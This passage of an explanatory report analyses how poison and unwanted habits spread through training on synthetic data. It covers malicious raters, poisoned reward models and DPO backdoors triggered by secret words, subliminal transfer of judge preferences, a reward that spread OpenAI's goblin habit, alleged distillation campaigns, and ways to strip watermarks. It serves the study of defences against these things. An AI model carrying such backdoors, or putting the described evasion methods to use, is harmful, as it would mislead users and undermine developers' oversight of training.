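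If the loop runs long enough, only the outputs with the highest reward survive. With many candidates to choose from, $t$ rounds of curation have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on a reward model while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The equivalent penalty has weight $1/t$, so it weakens with each round. A developer who only trains models to imitate curated text therefore optimises more strongly for the curator's preferences with every generation.

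Fresh human data limit the process, but Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ still ends up above its starting level. A rare behaviour with a reward gap of 1 would become rarer only if clean human data made up more than 63 per cent of each dataset.

Poison also has its own growth factor before anyone curates the outputs. If this factor and the effect of curation multiply while the poison is rare, the ordinary false value of e, with a factor of 0.11, would spread only if the reward gap were above 2.2, which means a curator preferring answers with the error nine times out of ten. The most successful Virus Infection Attack had a factor of 43, so a curator would have to reject its payload in about 98 per cent of two-way choices to make it shrink.

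### Malicious raters

Some of the people who choose may be working for the attacker. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a share $\phi$ of the raters is malicious and follows a different reward $\tilde r$, the rule for many candidates becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right].$$

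Suppose honest raters give poisoned outputs a reward of −1, malicious raters give them +3, and both groups give clean outputs 0. While the poison is rare, both averages in the rule are close to 1, so its share changes each round by a factor of

$$(1-\phi)e^{-1}+\phi e^{3}.$$

This factor exceeds 1 once more than about 3.2 per cent of raters are malicious. The table shows the rule's predictions for different shares of malicious raters.

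| Malicious raters | Change per round while the poison is rare | Poisoned share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −24% | 0% |
| 5% | +35% | 2.9% |
| 10% | +134% | 11% |
| 20% | +331% | 27% |

The poison stops growing because the malicious raters, who are 5 per cent of the total, make only 5 per cent of the choices. Once they can easily find poisoned outputs, having more available barely increases the number they choose, while honest raters keep discarding the poison. In this example, the poison would take over completely only if about 64 per cent of the raters were malicious.

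The low threshold of 3.2 per cent also depends on raters seeing many outputs. If each rater sees only four, a malicious rater will usually find no poison among them, and the threshold rises to about 18.5 per cent. Showing raters fewer outputs therefore gives more protection but slows improvement.

Wei and Zhang also ask when the loop still serves the honest users. With many candidates, their rule implies that the average of $e^{r}$ changes in one round by

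$$(1-\phi)\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e^{r},e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

The first term is never negative. The second depends on the covariance, which is positive if the malicious raters tend to like what honest users like and negative if they tend to like the opposite. As long as the covariance isn't negative, honest users' reward doesn't fall, and Wei and Zhang show that it moves towards its maximum. A negative covariance removes that guarantee. Careless raters who choose at random have a covariance of zero, so they slow the loop without reversing it.

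This condition protects the users' reward but doesn't guarantee that poison is kept out. Suppose honest raters can't see the payload and give it a reward of 0, while malicious raters still give it +3. The covariance is then zero and honest users are no less satisfied, but even if only 1 per cent of raters were malicious, a rare payload would grow by 19 per cent per round. Nothing would counteract this growth, so the payload would eventually take over, although this would take hundreds of rounds because so few of the choices are malicious.

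Wei and Zhang tested their theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Simulated users liked aeroplanes best and trucks least. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures, and a reward model selected 25,000 of them to train it for the next round. With unaltered preference labels, the generator made more and more aeroplanes. When attackers reversed a carefully chosen 20 per cent of the labels, the generator mostly made pictures from the least popular classes. Reversing 20 per cent at random did much less damage, though the results varied a lot between runs. The pictures still looked about as good as before, so a check on image quality would not have revealed the attack.

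Adding real pictures only partly helped. It pulled the generator back towards the mix of classes in the real pictures, which was better than the attackers' mix but not what users preferred. Real data don't show which outputs honest users would have chosen, so they can dilute the false choices but not correct them.

Dilution works better against a payload that never occurs in human text. In the example with 5 per cent malicious raters, the poison would die out if clean human data made up more than 26 per cent of each dataset. With 20 per cent malicious raters, the human share would have to exceed 77 per cent.

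### When the developer and the public take turns

Outputs often pass through two rounds of selection. The developer filters the model's training data, and later the public chooses which outputs to share, some of which return in the next web crawl. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop with the same choice rule, assuming that both sides' preferences stay fixed and that synthetic data eventually swamp the original data.

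If the developer and the public share some favourite outputs, only those survive. Variety disappears fastest when the two sides agree completely. Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the two sides share no favourites, the developer determines which outputs survive and the public can only choose among them. They also prove that no loop of this kind can at once keep content that only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from any starting point.

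The developer's advantage seems to depend on how the loop is set up. Suppose both sides choose among many candidates, and the next model trains only on what passes both selections. Ferbach and colleagues' rule then multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r_O}\times e^{r_P}$, where $r_O$ is the developer's reward and $r_P$ is the public's. The output with the highest combined reward wins, regardless of who chooses first. For example, an output that scores 0 with the developer and 3 with the public would beat one that scores 2 with the developer and 0 with the public.

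According to Falahati and colleagues, a payload that lowers the developer's score disappears no matter how much the public likes it. If the developer's and the public's rewards are added together instead, the payload can survive only if the public likes it enough to outweigh the drop in the developer's score. In both cases, an attacker who controls many accounts but not the developer's filter would do best with a payload that the filter doesn't detect.

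People's preferences may also change as they get used to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds this to the theory and finds that it changes where the loop settles and could make preferences and outputs drift together. Raters who disliked a payload at first might stop marking it down, which would weaken the honest selection in the example above.

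### Checkers that test only correctness

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace opinions with a test, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running the program. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied when this rescues training on synthetic data. In their theory, a simple classifier trains on labels that another model wrote, a share $p$ of which are wrong. The checker keeps a correct example with probability $\phi$ (unrelated to the share of malicious raters above) and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, the new classifier is perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

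$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and always wrong if $p$ is above it.

The condition $p<p_\star$ means that correct examples outnumber wrong ones after checking. Without a checker, the limit on $p$ is 50 per cent. A checker that keeps 90 per cent of correct examples and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 75 per cent. Real models don't switch so abruptly between perfect and useless, but the formula shows why a checker can be far from perfect and still help.

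Feng and colleagues then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate eigenvalues, characteristic numbers of a matrix. It learned from 200,000 solved examples and generated up to 10 million more. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked examples did worse than the one that generated them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. With a checker that let through about half of the wrong answers, the new model roughly matched the old one.

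Checking is harder when there is no exact answer, and the stronger model is not always the better checker. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write news summaries and compared ways of selecting the best ones. Llama 3 was a better summariser than Llama 2, but training on its selection gave about the same results as training on a random selection, while training on Llama 2's selection of its own summaries improved the model.

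We can conclude little about planted content from this, because $\phi$ and $\psi$ depend only on whether an answer is correct. A checker would often catch a wrong value of e, since it tends to make the final result wrong, but would miss an advertisement placed after a correct answer. If payloads are equally common in right and wrong answers, checking leaves their share unchanged.

Checking increases the poisoned share of the data if the poison occurs mostly in correct answers. Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 answers, 4,000 of them wrong, and 200 of the correct ones contain a payload. A perfect checker deletes the wrong answers and raises the poisoned share from 2 to 3.3 per cent. This could happen with the Biased-Roots attack, in which contractors do the task properly and add a message. The attack's password generators, which use predictable random numbers, could also pass a test that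 checked only whether the program ran and produced a password of the right length.

Correctness checks can also replace the reward model as the source of reward in reinforcement learning. That removes one target for the attacker, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data still planted a backdoor that bypassed a model's safety training.

A checker that is itself slightly wrong has a different effect over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a model that estimates a set of quantities $\theta$, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data that a checker accepts. The checker has its own belief $\theta_c$ and accepts a data point $(x,y)$ if

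$$|y-x^{\top}\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c,$$

that is, if $y$ is close enough to what the checker expects. Here $r$ sets how strict the checker is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise.

At first, filtering improves the model by removing random errors. In one of Yi and colleagues' experiments, an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits made much clearer digits after 40 rounds of filtered retraining, but its output deteriorated badly without the filter. In theory, though, the estimate eventually moves to $\theta_c$ and takes on any error in $\theta_c$. A stricter checker changes how fast the estimate gets there but not where it ends up.

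The result comes from a simple statistical model, but it suggests that developers should worry about the checker as much as the teacher. If the checker was trained on poisoned data, a chain that starts from a clean model could still end up with the checker's error.

### Poisoned reward models

A poisoned reward model can repeat the same error each time a developer uses it. Reward models learn from comparisons in which someone has marked one of two answers as better, so an attacker can poison the model by reversing some of these labels or adding comparisons. DPO trains a language model directly on the comparisons, so the same poison works without a reward model.

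Published attacks need surprisingly little poisoned data. *GREAT* (2025) notes that earlier studies steered models by poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of the comparisons. In one of these, by Rando and Tramèr, the model obeyed harmful requests when they contained a secret word. *SAFER* (2025) cites a DPO attack that planted a harmful backdoor by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the PoisonBench benchmark showed that many models were just as sensitive to small amounts of poison. This was true both for attacks that made models less helpful or more toxic and for attacks that made them mention a particular brand or politician.

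Other results are less alarming. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work in which an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 10 per cent of the comparisons favoured an answer that was negative about AI over a similar neutral one. After DPO, both models tested gave the negative answer a higher probability in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. But on new prompts, the attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time with a Pythia model and 7 per cent with a Qwen model.

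That gap probably exists because ranking two given answers is easier than writing one. Training can make a negative answer more likely than its neutral counterpart while both remain less likely than many other answers. Similarly, a poisoned reward model used for curation can multiply a payload only if the teacher sometimes writes it, and a reward tied to a trigger has no effect when no prompt contains the trigger.

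But if the payload does appear, a poisoned reward model is more persistent than a poisoned dataset, because it goes on favouring any new copies after the text has been cleaned. It then pushes in the same direction every round, as in Roe and colleagues' continual preference training.

### Judges with hidden preferences

Developers increasingly use ordinary language models as judges, and a judge may favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether such a preference can pass to a student model that generates all of its own training data (*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, 2026).

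The student and the judge were copies of the same Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. For each list, the researchers calculated how much more probable it became under the judge when a system prompt described the judge as loving a certain animal. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs.

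After DPO, the students tended to favour the judge's animal. Magistrali and colleagues compared them with students trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The normally trained students gave the animal a higher probability than the reversed-label students did on 96 per cent of the test questions for lions and 82 per cent for cats, but only 52 per cent for pandas, about what chance would give.

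In a second round, the trained students wrote new lists for the judge, which had opposite effects with two training methods. When students imitated the preferred lists, the difference between the normal and reversed students grew for all three animals. With DPO it shrank for all three, but was still larger than with imitation for cats and lions. The paper's summary mentions only that the preference can strengthen over repeated rounds.

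The effect also depended on access to the judge's probabilities. When the judge only chose between two lists, as most judges do in practice, the original model with an animal prompt did not pass on its preference. Judges that had acquired the preference through fine-tuning passed it on more successfully, but not consistently.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger test with a common training method called group relative policy optimisation. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, the judge gives each a score $r_i$, and the method converts the scores to

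$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Only the comparison within the group counts, so a judge that is generous to every answer teaches nothing by it, but a small consistent preference for some answers can add up over many groups.

The students were a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. They wrote lists of either numbers or invented words, and rules blocked the animals' names. Each judge was a copy of the student's model that a system prompt or fine-tuning had made favour one animal. It scored each list by the log probability it gave that list. Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge favoured a different animal, to separate the effect of the preference from the other effects of training.

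They planned 48 settings, each with a different combination of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two in which the student broke the rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved towards the judge's animal by more than chance could easily explain. In six of those 17, the student wrote only numbers.

The odds of one animal's name against the other's typically differed by only about 7 per cent between the two runs, and by about 18 per cent in the largest case. Even where the preference was measurable in the student's probabilities, it rarely changed the answers a user would see. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 settings, the students' choices changed in only two, and with 12 tests those two could easily be chance.

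The transfer fairly clearly comes from the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. Kim and Choi separated this from the part that both judges shared. In the two settings where they trained on the shared part alone, the student learned the format just as well, but the transfer disappeared. The differing part made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

They also found that the judges' preference showed up in the text as a bias towards invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and towards larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal prompt. The preference was only partly responsible for the transfer. Of six settings, transfer occurred in five when the prompt said that the judge loved the animal, in three when it said that the judge hated the animal, and in two when it only mentioned the animal.

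Judges from the other model family produced no clear transfer in any setting, nor did judges with 8 billion weights in the 16 combinations tested. These judges also preferred some of the student's answers over others, but they favoured different ones, which didn't move the student in the right direction. This agrees with the work on teachers' number lists, where transfer was strongest between copies of one model. Developers who use a copy of the student as its judge would be most exposed.

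The last experiments tested preferences about manners instead of animals, using judges such as one whose prompt said that it loved being rude or harsh. Transfer appeared at some point during training in seven of 12 settings, but by the end it was clear in only six, and in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by about one percentage point at most. An attacker could hardly rely on an effect this small. However, training lasted only 80 steps, and longer training or repeated generations might produce a larger effect.

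### How OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins

The best-documented case of a reward spreading an unwanted habit was an accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company wasn't very worried at the time, but the habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

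ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option was "Nerdy", with instructions to be playful and wise. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

OpenAI traced this to the reward it had used to train the personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers that used them. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and creature metaphors happened to score well.

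The developers gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions also rose in answers without the prompt. Those mentions started from a much lower level and grew by nearly the same proportion.

OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain the verbal habit, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so a filter for the two original words would have missed part of the problem.

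In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words from its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 after the personality was withdrawn. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

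This shows that a habit can outlast the feature that produced it and appear in a later model, but not how much of the persistence came from reusing the data. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples contained goblins, but the model began training before the investigation ended, so the old reward may also have shaped it directly. The habit's spread beyond the Nerdy prompt doesn't isolate the effect of reused data either, because that spread was already happening during reinforcement learning.

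To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train one model with the old data and a corrected reward, and another with filtered data and the old reward. It hasn't published that comparison, and it reports relative increases without the underlying rates, so outsiders can't calculate a growth factor for goblins.

Researchers can at least study the data route on its own. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses a dataset of answers to ordinary questions from a Qwen model that was prompted to be nerdy and to include a goblin in every answer. Models fine-tuned on these answers receive no reward for mentioning creatures, so any goblins they mention must come from the training text.

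## What do models inherit from other developers' models?

Models can pick up wording, mannerisms and factual errors from other companies' models if these appear in their training text. The most familiar sign is a model introducing itself by a rival's name. Unlike OpenAI's goblins, which stayed within that company's models, these names crossed between companies, and outsiders can rarely tell how.

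### Models that give a rival's name

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects several early cases. Answers from Spark, a model made by the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. When a user asked about Spark's programming interface, the answer linked to OpenAI's. ByteDance's Seed identified itself as GPT. In Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model made by Baidu. Answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, also stated that it came from Baidu and that Google had not developed it, even after the user switched to English.

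One explanation is that the developer deliberately trained the model on a rival's answers. Another is that the model learned from such answers in ordinary web text, where people post many chatbot conversations. iFlytek gave the second explanation, saying that widely used datasets contain OpenAI links. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, DeepSeek has similarly said that its V3 model learned from crawled web pages and that the company did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI. This doesn't rule out ChatGPT answers that the crawler happened to collect.

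For Spark, the link slightly favours web text, because OpenAI's developer pages appear all over the web. Chinese web pages that quote Wenxin would explain why Gemini-Pro made the mistake when asked in Chinese, but so would a Chinese dataset built from Wenxin's answers. Seed's answer fits either explanation. Li and colleagues also list GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. That mistake can be explained without another developer's model, because text written before GPT-4's release was unlikely to mention GPT-4.

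A later case has more possible causes. China-US Focus describes a user of Kimi, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's chatbot, who got a reply that identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Moonshot offers an interface that lets tools built for Claude run on Kimi. Such a tool may send standing instructions that call the model Claude, and Kimi could repeat the name. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also alleges that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, Claude wrote some of the "I'm Claude" replies that people received when they thought they were using Kimi.

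When a model gives the wrong name for itself, some names are stronger evidence of copying than others. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20 per cent of models trained on web text alone would call themselves ChatGPT under persistent questioning, and training on ChatGPT's answers would raise this to 40 per cent. Copying would then only double the chance that a model calls itself ChatGPT. If the figures for Claude were 1 per cent and 20 per cent, copying would make a model 20 times as likely to call itself Claude. Claude's name becomes weaker evidence as more of its answers appear online, because models can then pick up the name from web text.

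The training data would usually show where the wrong name came from, but developers rarely publish it. A developer could also retrain the model without the suspect answers and see whether the wrong name disappears. A copy of the model saved at the end of pretraining would help too. If the wrong name appears only after instruction tuning, web pages are an unlikely source, because developers choose the instruction-tuning examples themselves. But they may have taken those examples from a public collection that already contained a rival's answers, without ever prompting the rival's model.

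### Measuring the confusion

Li and colleagues tested 27 models and found that seven were confused about their identity. They concluded that these models had hallucinated, or made up, the identities they claimed, because their outputs had clearly different distributions from those of the models they named. The difference is good evidence against relabelling, where a company sells another company's model under a new name, but much weaker evidence against distillation. A student model that learned from some of a rival's answers, along with trillions of tokens of other text, could easily write differently from the rival overall.

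Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, made the opposite assumption, that a model giving the wrong name for itself is a sign of distillation. They took 50 questions about identity and automatically rewrote them until models made mistakes, so their rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. Their strict score is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known system. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

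DeepSeek-V3 scored 25 per cent on the strict measure and 7 per cent on a harder one that counted only prompts without identity-related words, so the wording of the questions had led to many of the wrong names.

The comparison between base models, which have finished only pretraining, and the tuned versions that users talk to is more informative.

| Model | Strict score, base | Strict score, tuned |
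|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of more distillation in the base models. But a base model has learned mainly from web text and has no name of its own yet, so when a prompt calls for an assistant's name, it tends to supply a common one. The table therefore supports the web-text explanation at least as well. It also suggests that a low score is weak evidence of where a model's data came from, because tuning can hide the wrong name almost completely. Claude's low score may reflect thorough training on its own identity.

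The best hint of copying in these results is that Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, while its open Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. Web text of the time would have mentioned Claude less often than GPT, so it is a less likely source of Qwen-Max's answers. Lee and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not confirm copying.

### What companies have disclosed about copying

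The companies that run the most capable models can see who sends them prompts. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to hide it, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer. Anthropic's September report covered seven companies. The table gives Anthropic's figures from both documents.

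| Company | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
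| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Anthropic linked the February campaigns to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that in some cases matched the public profiles of the companies' staff. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

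Some of the alleged copying was indirect. According to the September report, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude and kept the new answers for training.

The US government made similar accusations that month in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models as their sources. The advisory says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on material it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the listed sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which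 came out in August and September 2025. Those two models could have contributed only to later versions, after the stated period.

The replies have mostly come from the Chinese government. The Commerce Ministry rejected the charge that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). It later called the advisory groundless and accused the United States of "double standards" (KLKN-TV, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June 2026, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a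 SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology.

These remain allegations. Anthropic's traffic figures are better evidence than its claims about what happened to the answers afterwards, because it can count the requests it receives. But outsiders can check neither. Anthropic also competes with the companies it names and cites the campaigns in support of export controls. Distillation itself is not in doubt, since developers such as NVIDIA practise it openly.

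Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new measures have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent, but these measures do not affect answers already in circulation.

### Style, refusals, slant and errors

Models seem to inherit style most easily. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The fine-tuned models learned to sound like ChatGPT, and human raters at first found them about as good, but targeted tests showed that they had gained little of its factual accuracy. A model trained this way can therefore make its own mistakes in the confident tone it learned from another model.

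Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, and Llama 3.1 scored 3.63. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. Its style matched more closely than its content throughout.

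The ranking depends on the measure. When Lee and colleagues counted shared word pairs instead, DeepSeek-V3 scored only slightly above Llama and below a model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, above even the earlier GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 had the lowest similarity score, yet its larger base model had the highest strict score in the identity table. If both tests measured distillation, their results should agree more closely.

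Refusals are less certain to carry over. Anthropic said in its September report that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled without permission. Gudibande and colleagues found some transfer from ChatGPT. Student models trained on more of its answers produced less toxic text because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The choice of prompts could explain the difference. The campaigns Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, where Claude rarely has reason to refuse, and a developer can delete any refusals it collects. The student would then learn the teacher's skills without seeing examples of refusal.

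There is little direct evidence of political slant passing by accident between companies' deployed models. In the closest documented case, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek deliberately had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. The slant in Claude's answers would then have been one that DeepSeek requested. In the laboratory, a slant can also pass from teacher to student without anyone requesting it. A student model trained by Chaudhari and colleagues set even more of its children's poems in the United States than its teacher did.

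A wrong name is the easiest inherited factual error to recognise, because everyone knows the right answer. Such errors can have practical effects. A programmer who followed Spark's link would have ended up with another company's instructions. An inherited error about an obscure drug or a software setting would look like any other mistake, and no one would think to trace it to a teacher model.

### Why these habits cross between model families

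A student model picks up a visible habit by learning to predict its training text. If many answers in that text open with the same compliment, or say "I'm Claude", any capable model can learn the pattern, whatever its architecture or starting weights. Traits hidden in number lists usually pass on only if the student's base model is related to the teacher's, because the signal depends on how a particular model represents information.

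When one company trains a model on the output of another company's model, the new model also tends to pick up visible habits more than hidden backdoors. Outsiders can usually get only the text that a commercial model produces, and a backdoor that needs a trigger would seldom show up there.

The amount of text matters too. Anthropic found that a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a coding test, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the new defences (许, 2026). Full reasoning gives a student more to learn from, and presumably more verbal habits to copy.

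A very large collection can contain many examples of even a rare behavior. If Claude named itself in one answer in 100,000, 151 million exchanges would contain about 1,500 such answers, six times the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. A careful developer could find and remove those answers with a simple search for the name, so a model that never calls itself Claude may still have learned a great deal from it. According to the US advisory, MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product. In any transcripts from those sessions, the tool might call itself a MiniMax product instead of Claude.

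### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a company adds to its model's text so that it can recognise the text later. In a common design, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part before each new token, and the model slightly favours green. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, and $G$ of $n$ tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

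$$z=\frac{G-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Ordinary text gives a $z$ near 0. A student trained on watermarked answers learns some of the preference for green tokens, and this shows in its own writing. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student picks green 51 per cent of the time. In 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 2, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 44 tries. In 100,000 tokens, $z$ is 6.3, and the odds against that happening by chance are more than a billion to one.

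Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a watermark in one model's output can be detected in a student model trained on it. When the student's weights were open, they could detect training on watermarked instructions even if only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked, with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 of getting such a result by chance. Unlike a wrong name, a secret watermark is unlikely to arise by coincidence. But it can't show that the developer trained on watermarked answers deliberately, because they can also reach a student through the web.

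The trace can also be removed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, eliminated it by rewriting the training text to target the watermark. They could also cancel the student's preference for green tokens as it generated text, which preserved what the student had learned from the teacher. A negative test therefore proves little, though a positive one is still strong evidence that a teacher's text reached the student.

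### One teacher, many students

If many developers copy the same few models, their own models may share the same mistakes. The US advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. NVIDIA included Kimi K3, DeepSeek and GLM models among its teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super. The advisory accuses the makers of all three of distilling Claude and GPT. If the allegations are true, a habit of Claude's could have reached an American company's model through a Chinese one, and three apparently separate teachers could all have learned from the same model.

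This makes it less reliable to ask several models and trust what they agree on. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on about 0.01 per cent of questions, but if they learned the same errors from one teacher, all three give the same wrong answer on 5 per cent.

A teacher model can pass its preferences to a student by scoring answers, even if the student never trains on the teacher's text. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude to grade answers. Searching the student's training data for Claude's phrases would miss this influence, because the student or another model wrote the answers that Claude approved.

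A developer who copies a model without its maker's cooperation sees only the model's answers to the developer's own prompts. The developer can't inspect the model's training data, ask the maker about known faults, or learn that the maker has since found a problem. Buying logged conversations from a vendor adds another risk, because the vendor could alter them before the sale and the buyer would have no original to compare them with.

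The teacher's owner could alter answers as well. The US advisory recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copies are worth less. This resembles poisoning, although the aim is to protect the teacher. According to the advisory, the accused companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An altered answer that passed those checks could affect a student, and then the models of other developers who had done nothing wrong.

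There is no publicly known case of deliberate poison spreading this way into a deployed model. This is little reassurance, because the disclosures are about who copied whom, and hardly anyone outside these companies can examine the data. People noticed the wrong names because they were absurd. A planted preference for one supplier's software, or a slightly unsafe default in generated code, could spread the same way without attracting attention.

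## How can a developer keep poison out of the next model?

A developer needs defences at several stages, because each one stops only some kinds of poison. Controlling the prompts keeps out simple backdoors, searching the teacher's answers removes some visible payloads, and changes to training can weaken traits that nobody can see in the text. Each of these defences let some poison through in tests, so the developer also has to test the finished student model.

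### Prompts

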